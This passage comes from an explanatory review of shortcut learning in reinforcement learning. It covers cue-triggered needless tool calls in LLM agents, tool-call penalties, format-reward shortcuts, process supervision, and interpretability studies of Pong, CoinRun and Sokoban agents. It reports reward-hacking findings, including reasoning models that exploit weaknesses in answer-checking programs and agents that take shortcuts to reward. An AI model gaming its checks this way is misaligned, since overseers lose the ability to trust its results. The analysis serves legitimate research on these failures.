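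This calculation doesn't distinguish useful searches from useless ones. If three of the six correct responses included a search that didn't help, training reinforces those searches as strongly as the steps that produced the answer. If all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero, and training has no effect on whether the model searches.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way on ordinary factual questions. By step 50, it searched in almost every response. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about half. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) reports that agents trained on final answers also sometimes failed to search at all or wrote invalid queries.

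### Cues that trigger needless searches

An agent may search needlessly out of general habit or because something irrelevant in the prompt triggers it. *Spurious Tool Use* tests for the second cause. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems from DeepMath, where running Python code helps. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, about two passes through the data, with eight responses per question.

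In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The first cue was a line resembling a web index entry, the second was a tag reading "REFERENCE", and the third was an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. During training, an agent that searches whenever it sees the cue does as well as one that works out what each question needs. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish between the two, just as it doesn't distinguish between going to the coin and going to the end of the level in CoinRun.

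In the test, the agent received each maths problem twice, once with the cue and once without. Only the cue changed, so any consistent difference in how often the agent searched must come from it. The test used new DeepMath problems and problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset not used in training.

| Cue used in training | DeepMath: searches with / without cue | Difference (points) | GSM8K: searches with / without cue | Difference (points) |
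|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | 39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | 9.5 |

The cues had almost no effect on the original model or on agents trained on the same questions without them, and for those agents the differences were never above 1.8 points. Training with the cues therefore created the response to them. In the terms used for the robot, detecting the cue is a shallow feature with respect to moving it onto maths problems. This is unusually direct behavioural evidence that training conditions affect which features an agent learns, although the researchers didn't examine the network and ran each condition with only one random seed.

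Needless searches often did little harm. With the web index line, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems instead of 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An agent can ignore irrelevant search results and still solve the problem, so a test that scores only answers would miss most of this behaviour. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy much more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The searches can't explain all of that loss, because the agent searched on fewer than 10% of the problems.

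### Competence and the meaning of the cue

The researchers also tried the reverse. They added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems, then tested whether these cues made the agent run Python needlessly on factual questions. The cues had no larger effect on this agent than on agents trained without them.

The researchers suggest that an agent connects a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on held-out maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Another explanation is that code cues might be weaker triggers in general, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two subjects.

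| Questions that carried the cue in training | Search-related cues | Code-related cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy improved) | 7.7 to 39.2 points more searching | 0 to 3.5 points more searching |
| Maths (accuracy did not improve) | −1.2 to 2.2 points more use of Python | −0.3 to 5.2 points more use of Python |

Only one combination of cue and task produced a large effect. Code cues on factual questions had little effect, even though the model improved on the task. The cue's meaning also mattered, presumably because the model already associated words like "reference" with looking things up.

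The evidence for competence is weaker. The researchers never varied it, for example by training longer on maths until accuracy improved. "Competence" is also an awkward name for what differed, which was starting accuracy. Agents trained without cues started at 25% on factual questions and 58% on maths, but ended up about equally good at both, answering about 55% and 56% correctly in the final tests.

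Another explanation is that the effect depends on how much reward the tool adds during training. GRPO reinforces a tool call when responses that include it score higher than responses to the same question that don't. Searching probably accounted for much of the improvement on factual questions, so training would have strongly reinforced it, along with whatever predicted it. If Python calls made little difference to accuracy on maths, training would have reinforced them only weakly, with or without a cue. On this account, the cue would affect a model that is weak at maths and gains a lot from Python, but not a strong one that gains nothing.

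### How often the cue has to be right

The researchers then added the answer-tag instruction to some of the maths problems during training and varied the share of questions with the cue that were factual.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Extra searching on DeepMath (points) | Extra searching on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
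| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappeared below 80%. The researchers describe this as a threshold but leave open whether it applies to other cues or longer training. They tested only this cue and did one run at each level, so a different random seed might move the drop or make it more gradual.

Exceptions were much less effective here than in CoinRun, where a few moved coins greatly reduced the failure. One likely reason is that an agent loses its reward when it misses a coin, but a needless search on a maths problem doesn't lower the reward if the answer is still right. The exceptions therefore reduce how often training reinforces searching when the cue is present, but don't discourage it.

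### Charging for needless tool calls

To discourage needless calls directly, the researchers added a penalty for each one. The total reward for a response is

r_total = r_task + Σ r_nec,

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every tool call, with r_nec equal to −0.5 if the call was unnecessary and 0 if it was necessary. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges each call. It receives the question, the type of tool and what the agent typed into it. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool.

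Suppose a maths problem carries the web index line. The agent searches the web, ignores the results, runs a long calculation in Python and answers correctly. If the judge labels the search unnecessary and the calculation necessary, the reward is 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The same response without the search earns 1. Before the penalty was added, both responses earned the same reward, so GRPO reinforced them equally. With the penalty, it favours the response without the search. The penalty can also outweigh the reward for a correct answer. A correct response with three unnecessary searches earns −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer with no tool calls earns.

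The 0.5 is a fixed penalty weight on a behavioural constraint. The penalty almost eliminated searching on the maths tests, where agents searched on at most 0.3% of problems with the cue present. On cued problems, their accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher on DeepMath and 6 to 10 points higher on GSM8K than that of agents trained with the cue but no penalty. The comparison with agents trained without the cue was less clear. On DeepMath problems with the web index line, the penalised agent scored 55.2% and the agent trained without the cue scored 59.0%.

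The researchers conclude that the penalty removes needless searches without reducing task performance, but the published results for the penalised agents cover only maths. They don't include accuracy or search rates on factual questions, which often require searches. An agent that had stopped searching altogether could have produced the same results, just as an agent that stands still in the cliff example never falls.

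### The judge's knowledge

Whether the agent keeps making necessary searches depends on how often the judge mislabels them as unnecessary. Suppose one search raises the chance of answering a factual question correctly from 25% to 56%, roughly the improvement these agents made in training. Without searching, the agent earns 0.25 on average. Searching earns 0.56 if the judge always labels the search necessary, but only 0.06 if the judge always labels it unnecessary, because of the 0.5 penalty. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as the judge mislabels it less than 62% of the time. If the search raises accuracy by only 10 points, this limit falls to 20%.

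Such errors are likely because the judge evaluates what a competent model could do rather than what this agent can do. GPT-5 Nano might be able to name the author of an obscure novel and therefore label the search unnecessary, even though the 7-billion-parameter agent can't name the author without it.

The share of questions that Tang and colleagues' agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Because this share changes during training, their method has the agent attempt each training question both with and without search. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question is penalized. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in a successful attempt. Otherwise, there is no penalty. The penalties affect only fully correct answers and begin only after ordinary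 training has stopped improving the agent.

The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two standard sets of factual questions, with no added cues. They then tested the models on seven sets, five of which were not used in training. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
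| Full method | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Need for search estimated once, before training | 42.8% | 1.07 |
| Penalties from the beginning | 40.9% | 0.95 |

Both simpler versions searched a little less and answered fewer questions correctly, which suggests that they discouraged some useful searches. In a preliminary experiment, a fixed penalty on search calls did worse still. Accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Even with the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered alone.

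The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* gives frequent feedback, but it also supplies knowledge that neither the answers nor the training questions contained, namely that maths problems don't need a web search. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this knowledge and how much came from penalising searches at all. Training another agent with the same penalty for every search, and also testing it on factual questions, would separate the two effects.

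### Larger models and natural training data

As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the cue experiment with a larger model or with naturally occurring cues. Tang and colleagues used natural questions but measured needless searching in general and did not test what triggered it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that needless searching was particularly common in models trained to reason at length, but it did not test individual cues either.

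Results from one family of models may not carry over to others. Both *Spurious Tool Use* and Tang and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5 models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with incorrect rewards greatly improved the accuracy of a related model, Qwen3-8B, but hardly affected Llama and OLMo models of similar size. The researchers link such gains to memorised answers, but they saw weaker signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Similarly, the web index line might have less effect on a model pretrained on different text.

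There is some evidence that more capable systems also take shortcuts, though of a different kind. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested reasoning models, including leading commercial ones, on problems that required inferring a general rule. Some models exploited weaknesses in the program that checked their answers instead of finding the rule. This happened more often on harder problems and when the models used more computation to answer. Greater ability may therefore not remove shortcuts, but these results don't show whether a larger model would search the web in response to a stray tag.

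### Rewards for the format of a response

Designers can also reward a model for showing its reasoning. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two such rewards. The strict reward accepted only a block of reasoning inside thinking tags followed by an answer inside answer tags. The composite reward accepted any alternation of the two blocks, or an answer block alone. Under both, the model earned a separate reward for answering correctly.

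The researchers trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from five families, using three training algorithms. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by updating only a small set of added weights. They expected models trained with the composite reward to reason at length on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones. Instead, every model ended up using only the answer block.

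| Task | Strict reward: average accuracy | Composite reward: average accuracy | Models that did better with the strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.7% | 82.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Programming (rStar-Coder) | 68.6% | 65.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Logical reading (ReClor) | 77.8% | 73.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Planning puzzles | 73.3% | 70.3% | 5 of 6 |

The composite reward usually led to lower accuracy. Every model dropped the thinking tags, but the models hadn't necessarily stopped reasoning. In several of the published sample responses, the model works through the problem step by step inside the answer tags. In another, it writes only an incorrect number.

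The researchers also gave the models different instructions. They told the model trained with the strict reward to think first and then answer, and told the one trained with the composite reward that it could choose to think if it wasn't comfortable answering. The difference in instructions may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The researchers didn't test the trained models on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so the results don't show whether dropping the thinking block affects transfer.

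If the thinking block improves accuracy, the models lost some reward by dropping it. A correct answer earned 3 and a wrong one −5, so an extra 4 percentage points of accuracy on school maths would add 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 reward per problem. Responses with and without the thinking block earned the same format reward of 3, while an unacceptable format earned −4. An answer block alone is a simple way to earn the format reward, and the small gain from thinking first may be hard to detect in a few sampled responses.

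In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three formats equally but allowed each response to match only one. The models always settled on the simplest, a final answer in a box with no closing tag after it, even though their instructions described the most complex. They may have produced the simplest format most often at the start, so that training reinforced it before they had tried the others enough. When the formats could overlap and the most complex earned four times the reward of the simplest, the models still learned the simplest first. They made little progress on the other two for 150 to 200 steps, then learned both together.

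Language-model training often includes a penalty that limits how far the model moves from its starting probabilities, and the weight of this penalty also had an effect. With a weight of 0.1, a model discovered the short format and earned a high reward, but with a weight of 0.3 it did not discover the format and earned less. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a stronger constraint can block a shortcut by limiting learning in general. *Spurious Tool Use* set the weight to zero, so its results don't show whether the penalty would have weakened the response to the cue.

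### The argument that step rewards exclude shortcuts

Instead of rewarding the format, designers can check whether each step is correct. This is called process supervision, and the model that scores the steps is a process reward model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that such rewards do more than provide frequent feedback, because they also rule out shortcuts. Their argument has three main assumptions:

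- In training, once the shortcut feature is known, the feature that captures the real reasoning gives no further information about the reward.
- The shortcut feature is much easier to learn.
- A shortcut goes straight from the question to the answer and cannot produce valid intermediate steps.

They conclude from the first two that a model rewarded only for answers can earn close to the maximum training reward with the shortcut, and that training favours this solution. More training data of the same kind does not help. They conclude from the third that no shortcut can be optimal if every step must pass a check, because a shortcut loses reward at the earlier steps even if it gets the final answer right.

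The last conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. The theorem applies if the shortcut fails the step checks, which depends on the evaluator. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* is a simple step evaluator, so its reward formula illustrates this. Suppose the judge had learned the same association as the agent and approved any search on a question with the web index line. The table shows the reward for solving a maths problem that carries the line.

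| Response | Sound judge | Judge that trusts the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, one needless search | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct answer, no search | 1 | 1 |

The needless search passes the second judge's check, so the reward no longer gives the agent any reason to avoid it. The theorem's condition does not hold in this case, so the case does not contradict the theorem. Under process supervision, whether the agent learns to avoid needless searches depends on whether the judge catches them.

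Chen and colleagues argue that step rewards still work even if the evaluator has shortcuts of its own, as long as these are not perfectly aligned with the model's. They suggest combining different evaluators to make overlap less likely. But even a partial overlap can leave very little pressure against the model's shortcut. If the judge approves 90% of the needless searches on cued problems, the average penalty for each search falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Training can also increase the overlap, because it reinforces whatever the evaluator approves. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in process reward models, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier work finding that such models often rely on superficial consistency.

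Chen and colleagues' experiments support process supervision more strongly than the theorem does. The team rewrote 472 maths problems with changed rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model that applies the familiar rule will answer incorrectly even if it has detected the new one. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Model | Answer rewards: usual rules / changed rules | Step rewards: usual rules / changed rules |
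|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.0% / 38.1% | 69.9% / 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 79.2% / 43.6% | 81.1% / 73.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 46.4% / 22.0% | 47.8% / 36.8% |

Step rewards barely affected accuracy under the usual rules but raised it by 15 to 30 points under the changed ones. The researchers also trained probes on problems where a familiar symbol stood for a different operation, such as a plus sign that meant multiplication. The probes could identify the operation in the deeper layers of models trained with step rewards, but in models trained with answer rewards they could identify only the symbol. The probe results come from one run per model, but this is one of the few studies to report differences in both what the network represents and how it performs under new conditions.

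The experiment doesn't show that answer rewards caused the weakness. The models had learned the usual order of operations long before this training, and the researchers don't report how well the models handled the changed rules before it. They also give few details about the step evaluator or the training problems, so it is unclear whether the models trained with step rewards had already practised following changed rules. Chen and colleagues note that they tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters, and that many real shortcuts are subtler than a reversed rule.

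*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids an unreliable evaluator by using a task where a program can check the reasoning exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain decisions made by rules written in code. A checker that looked only at the final decision could not distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and it selected the wrong one 50.4% of the time. But removing a single rule from the code made its decisions wrong in about 10% of the 124,416 possible cases, so even exact checking depends on the rules it contains.

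## Inspecting features and forecasting failure

Unlike a language model, an agent that plays a video game doesn't write out the steps that lead to its actions. To learn which features it uses, researchers have to examine its network or build an agent whose rules people can read. Most of the studies below connect features with failure in new conditions. The last one instead forecasts an agent's behaviour from its training history.

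### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other player misses. An agent can win easily without following the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this in their SCoBots, which choose actions in three steps:

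1. Software lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the distance between two of them.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, picks the action.

PPO trains a small neural network to do the third step, then another algorithm converts that network into the tree. The lists of objects and relations are concept bottlenecks. The policy can use only the quantities on these lists, so a person can follow each decision.

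When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they found that it moved the agent's paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

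This is the same problem as the charger beside the red door. In ordinary Pong, an agent loses almost nothing by using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. The paddle's position becomes a shallow feature if someone hides the opponent or stops it from following the ball.

### What importance maps missed

Researchers often use importance maps to inspect conventional agents, which learn from the screen image. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. For the PPO and DQN agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good human player would watch all three, so the maps gave no sign of a problem.

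An importance map shows which parts of the image matter but not what the network uses them for. An agent might look at the opponent's paddle to aim away from it or to estimate the ball's height. The map would highlight the paddle in both cases.

The researchers distinguished between these possibilities by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. An agent that tracked the ball should still return it. On ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the conventional PPO agents averaged 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, the PPO agents and the SCoBots both fell to about the level of random play. The DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

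Hiding the opponent also produces an image unlike any in training, which could disrupt a network for other reasons. Blüml and colleagues avoided this by freezing the opponent while the ball approaches the agent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents' performance also drops with the opponent frozen. A SCoBot's tree also shows directly which quantity the policy used. The conventional networks have no such tree, so the evidence that they learned the same shortcut comes from their behaviour.

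### Taking the opponent off the list

To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, removed other concepts they considered irrelevant, and trained the agents again. The corrected agents averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original SCoBots, and continued to play well with the opponent hidden.

Hiding the opponent could not change the agent's actions, because the opponent was no longer among the policy's inputs. The score on ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without information about the opponent. The researchers explain that it can do so by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

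The correction required a person to notice the shortcut and know that the ball was enough. The original SCoBots had the ball's position on their list but used the paddle instead, so the bottleneck didn't prevent the shortcut. This fits Blüml and colleagues' finding that agents given objects instead of images still lose points when a game changes.

The method also needs a reliable list of objects. In most of these experiments, software read the list from the console's memory. The researchers simulated a less reliable detector by omitting 5% of objects and shifting the others by a few pixels. Agents that used a neural network for the third step still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. For a game such as Ms. Pac-Man, the list would also have to describe the maze.

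Reading the tree for Kangaroo revealed a different problem, this time with the reward. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the original SCoBots stayed there and did that. Removing an object from their inputs would not have been the right remedy. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, the agents completed the level.

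### A causal model of Pong

Dillies and colleagues propose correcting such shortcuts with a causal world model, which describes how each object's movement depends on other things in the game. An agent that planned with an accurate model of Pong could work out that the ball moves the same way whether or not the opponent is visible.

Their program, COMET, extracts the model from a recording of the screen and the console's memory. For Pong, the recording showed a person playing one game of about 8,000 steps. COMET searches for short formulas that relate the objects on the screen to numbers in memory. For example, it might find that the ball's height on the screen equals a certain number minus 14. It then searches for formulas that predict how that number changes at each step, and finds that another number, the ball's vertical speed, is added to it. Finally, a language model suggests a name for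 each number.

COMET correctly identified the numbers for the positions of the ball and paddles and for the ball's speed in each direction, but it got the opponent's movement wrong. In the game's program, the opponent moves down when the ball is below it. COMET instead produced a formula in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. That formula is simpler and fits the vast majority of the recorded steps, because the opponent usually keeps level with the ball. COMET therefore treated a correlation as a cause, much as the agents had.

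The researchers suggest fixing this by changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether that directly changes the opponent's next movement. They made such changes by hand to test parts of the model, but COMET doesn't yet make them automatically.

The COMET study did not train an agent with the extracted model, so it remains unclear whether this approach would remove the paddle shortcut. The approach also requires access to a simulator's memory. The theorems on recoverable world models show how to infer a model from a capable agent's choices, whereas COMET extracts one from the game.

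### Readable features in CoinRun

Researchers can sometimes identify features in a conventional network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun from the screen image. They identified parts of the network that seemed to detect particular hazards, then edited its weights by hand to make the agent blind to some of those hazards. They checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail.

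Disabling part of a network gives stronger evidence of its role than a plausible label does. Suppose researchers think that one part detects enemies. If disabling it makes the agent run into enemies but still avoid other hazards, the label is probably right. If the agent runs into everything, the part probably has a more general role.

Hilton and colleagues also proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that features become easier for people to interpret as training becomes more varied. To test it, they trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels and found that the share of features they could interpret tended to rise with the agents' performance on new levels.

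The larger number of levels could have caused both improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that readable features make an agent more robust. Variety also helps only if the training levels vary the property that changes in the test. In the relocated-coin test, for example, the training levels varied the hazards but not the coin's position. A network trained on them could have very readable hazard detectors and still make no use of the coin.

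### Why changing a feature is stronger evidence than reading it

Suppose the robot's network contains two numbers, one encoding which side the charger is on and the other which side the red door is on. The policy turns towards the side given by the door number and does not use the charger number.

| Situation | Number for the charger | Number for the door | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room | Left | Left | Left |
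| Charger moved to the right | Right | Left | Left |
| Charger moved, researcher changes the charger number | Left | Left | Left |
| Charger moved, researcher changes the door number | Right | Right | Right |

A probe could read the charger's side from this network with perfect accuracy, even in rooms where the robot drives away from the charger. As in the hide-and-seek study, this would show only that the information is present. Changing the number for an object tests whether the policy uses that information. Changing the charger's number never affects the robot's turn, but changing the door's number does.

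Probes can also mislead researchers about what information is present. In the training rooms, the charger and door are always on the same side, so a probe trained only in those rooms to find the charger could learn to read the number for the door instead. Nobody would notice until the probe was tested in a room where the charger and door were on different sides.

Interventions have weaknesses too. A large change can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal play, and the agent may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the feature. Researchers can check for this by making random changes of the same size. Interventions also show a feature's effect only in the situations tested.

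### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods to study an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. Sokoban is a common test of planning because the player has to push boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

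The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions describe a route for the agent and a route for each box, which the probes could detect before the agent carried them out. The routes developed over several rounds of computation inside the network, much as a search program extends and revises a plan.

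They then intervened to check whether the agent used these plans. In levels with a short route and a longer one, they altered the network's activity in the directions the probes had learned, so that it represented the longer route. They could steer the agent onto that route. Since the puzzle hadn't changed, the altered plan must have caused the change in behaviour.

The experiment tests whether this agent uses what it encodes to plan, a question that the theorems on recoverable world models leave open. But an agent that plans can still rely on a shallow feature. The robot might plan an excellent route around the furniture to the red door. Researchers could move the charger and read the planned route before the robot sets off. If the route still ended at the door, they could predict the failure.

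### Recognition regret and decision regret

A network may fail because it lacks the information it needs or because it has that information and uses it badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two separately. They divide an agent into a recognition network, which turns the image into a state representation, and a decision network, which turns the representation into an action. Its total regret is then the sum of two parts:

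recognition regret = (best possible return) − (best return with this recognition network)

decision regret = (best return with this recognition network) − (actual return)

Suppose the robot earns −20 after someone moves the charger, and the best possible return is 7. The researchers then keep its recognition network fixed and retrain only the decision network in the new rooms, and the robot earns 5. Its recognition regret is 7 − 5 = 2, and its decision regret is 5 − (−20) = 25. The representation still contained most of the information needed to find the charger, but the original decision network didn't use it properly.

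The best possible returns are usually unknown, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate them by training one agent entirely in the new environment and retraining only the decision network of another. To check the method, they forced agents to take random actions, which produced mostly decision regret. Masking random parts of the image produced mostly recognition regret, as expected.

The choice of new environment affects how a failure is classified. If the charger were opposite the red door in every new room, a retrained decision network could learn to drive away from the door. The original failure would then count as decision regret, even if the recognition network had never represented the charger.

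### The frame counter

Hüyük and colleagues tested the idea on a version of Pong that had no randomness and restarted as soon as either player scored. Because the starting position was always the same, an agent could win by memorising a sequence of moves and when to make them. They added a bar at the top of the screen that showed how many frames had passed. They also placed a distracting picture beside the game, which showed the same information in one of two styles.

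They trained four kinds of agent with PPO, hiding different parts of the screen from each, and then tested two changes. In the first, the game ran for a random number of frames before the counter started, so the counter no longer matched the ball's position. In the second, the distracting pictures appeared in new styles. The table shows average regret on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum.

| What the agent could see | Regret in training | New starting positions: recognition / decision | New picture styles: recognition / decision |
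|---|---|---|---|
| Game, counter and pictures | 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.652 | 0.002 / 0.696 |
| Game and pictures | 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.641 |
| Game only | 0.006 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.001 / 0.005 |
| Counter only | 0.023 | 0.737 / 0.217 | 0.002 / 0.021 |

All four kinds of agent played almost perfectly in training. The agents that saw only the counter failed from new starting positions, mostly because of recognition regret. The counter no longer indicated where the ball was, so no decision network could have done well with it. New picture styles didn't affect these agents because they couldn't see the picture.

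The agents that saw everything also failed from new starting positions, but nearly all of their regret was decision regret. Their recognition networks still contained enough information to play well, since retraining only the decision network restored nearly perfect play. A probe might well have found the ball's position in these networks, even though the policies failed. Hiding the counter during training removed the problem, which suggests that the agents had been using it.

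The researchers call the first kind of representation under-specific because it leaves out something the agent needs, and the second over-specific because it includes irrelevant details that can affect the agent's actions. Either kind can lead to a shallow feature. Fixing an under-specific representation requires adding information, while an over-specific one may need only a better decision network.

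### Smaller representations and the colour of a door

In another experiment, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. During training, the door was red at the north end of a wall, green in the centre and blue at the south end. In the test, it was always grey. An agent that saw the full picture had almost no regret in training but a regret of 0.911 in the test, with 0.264 from recognition and 0.647 from decisions. This split is uncertain, since both parts had standard deviations of nearly 0.4.

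Because most of the regret came from decisions, Hüyük and colleagues tried to make the network discard irrelevant details by shrinking its representation from the original 64 channels. With fewer channels, decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose, and the total didn't improve. The rise in recognition regret was small until they reduced the representation to 16 channels. They concluded that the smaller networks had come to rely on the colour of the door.

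This supports the earlier argument that a limit on information can favour a shortcut. A small representation has less room to encode both a door's location and its colour, and colour was enough during training. But the researchers changed the size of the network rather than penalising the agent for using information, and the two limits may have different effects.

Dividing regret this way helps explain a failure. But it requires training in the new conditions, so designers can't use it to predict failures in conditions they haven't built yet.

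### What 298 agents preferred

Brown and Young tried to predict behaviour in new conditions from training history alone. They used PPO to train agents in small random mazes, and the agents received each maze as an image. In the simplest kind of training, every maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Since the goal was always both red and a cross, an agent would get the same reward whether it looked for red or for a cross.

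Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, a different red or black object for each copy. This produced 12 + (12 × 8) = 108 agents. They trained the rest with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298. The paper reports 190 distinct training pipelines, which may include only those with distractors, since each agent had one random seed and 298 − 108 = 190.

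Each test maze contained two objects, chosen from 24 combinations of colour and shape, which gave 276 different pairs. Some objects had a new colour, green, or one of two new shapes. For each pair, the researchers ran every agent 100 times and recorded which object, if any, it reached first within 200 steps.

They first checked whether the choices were consistent. For each agent, they scored every object using the Elo system for ranking chess players. An object with a score 200 points higher than another should win about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

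This figure measures how orderly an agent's preferences are. To calculate the scores, the researchers had to watch the same agent choose between about 200 other pairs of objects, so the figure doesn't show how accurately they could forecast its choices before testing it.

The scores also showed that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly sought red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and taught the agent less about the new shape.

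### Latent policy gradients

To forecast preferences, Brown and Young simulate training with a much simpler model than the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters. They call the method latent policy gradients. It represents what an agent has learned with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix S describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how much learning about one feature carries over to another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

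P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).

The simulated training gradually changes w to increase

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards unpredictability, which prevents P from getting too close to 1 and so allows for agents that don't always succeed. For each stage of training, the method makes 100 updates of the form

w ← w + (1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ.

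As a result, each update changes the goal's value v by (1 − τv) P(1 − P) times the squared length of Sᵀφ. This length is greater for features the agents learn about easily.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the recorded choices. There are 57 fitted numbers in total, and all the agents share them. With the published values, the simulation for a red cross starts at v = −1.38, so P = 0.20. The fitted τ is 0.698, and the squared length is 12.57. The first update increases v by

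(1 + 0.698 × 1.38) × 0.20 × 0.80 × 12.57 ≈ 3.96.

The value v rises to 2.58, and the probability of reaching the goal rises to 0.93. The next update lowers v slightly because the term 1 − τv is now negative. The simulation settles where this term is zero, at v = 1/0.698 ≈ 1.43, which gives a probability of 0.81.

The same updates also change the values of other objects that share features with the goal. At the end of this simulation, a blue cross has a value of 0.57 and a red ring has a value of −1.34. The forecast uses e⁰·⁵⁷ ≈ 1.77 for the blue cross, e⁻¹·³⁴ ≈ 0.26 for the red ring, and 1 for reaching neither. Dividing each number by their sum gives predicted probabilities of 58% for the blue cross, 9% for the red ring and 33% for neither, so an agent trained only on red crosses should usually go to the blue cross.

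The model also explains why training on one red object interferes with learning about another. If the simulated agent trains on red rings first, the value of a red cross rises from −1.38 to −0.45 before the agent has encountered one. Training on red crosses then has to raise the value by 1.89 instead of 2.82, so w changes by a third less and the agent learns less about crosses.

### Forecasts for new kinds of training

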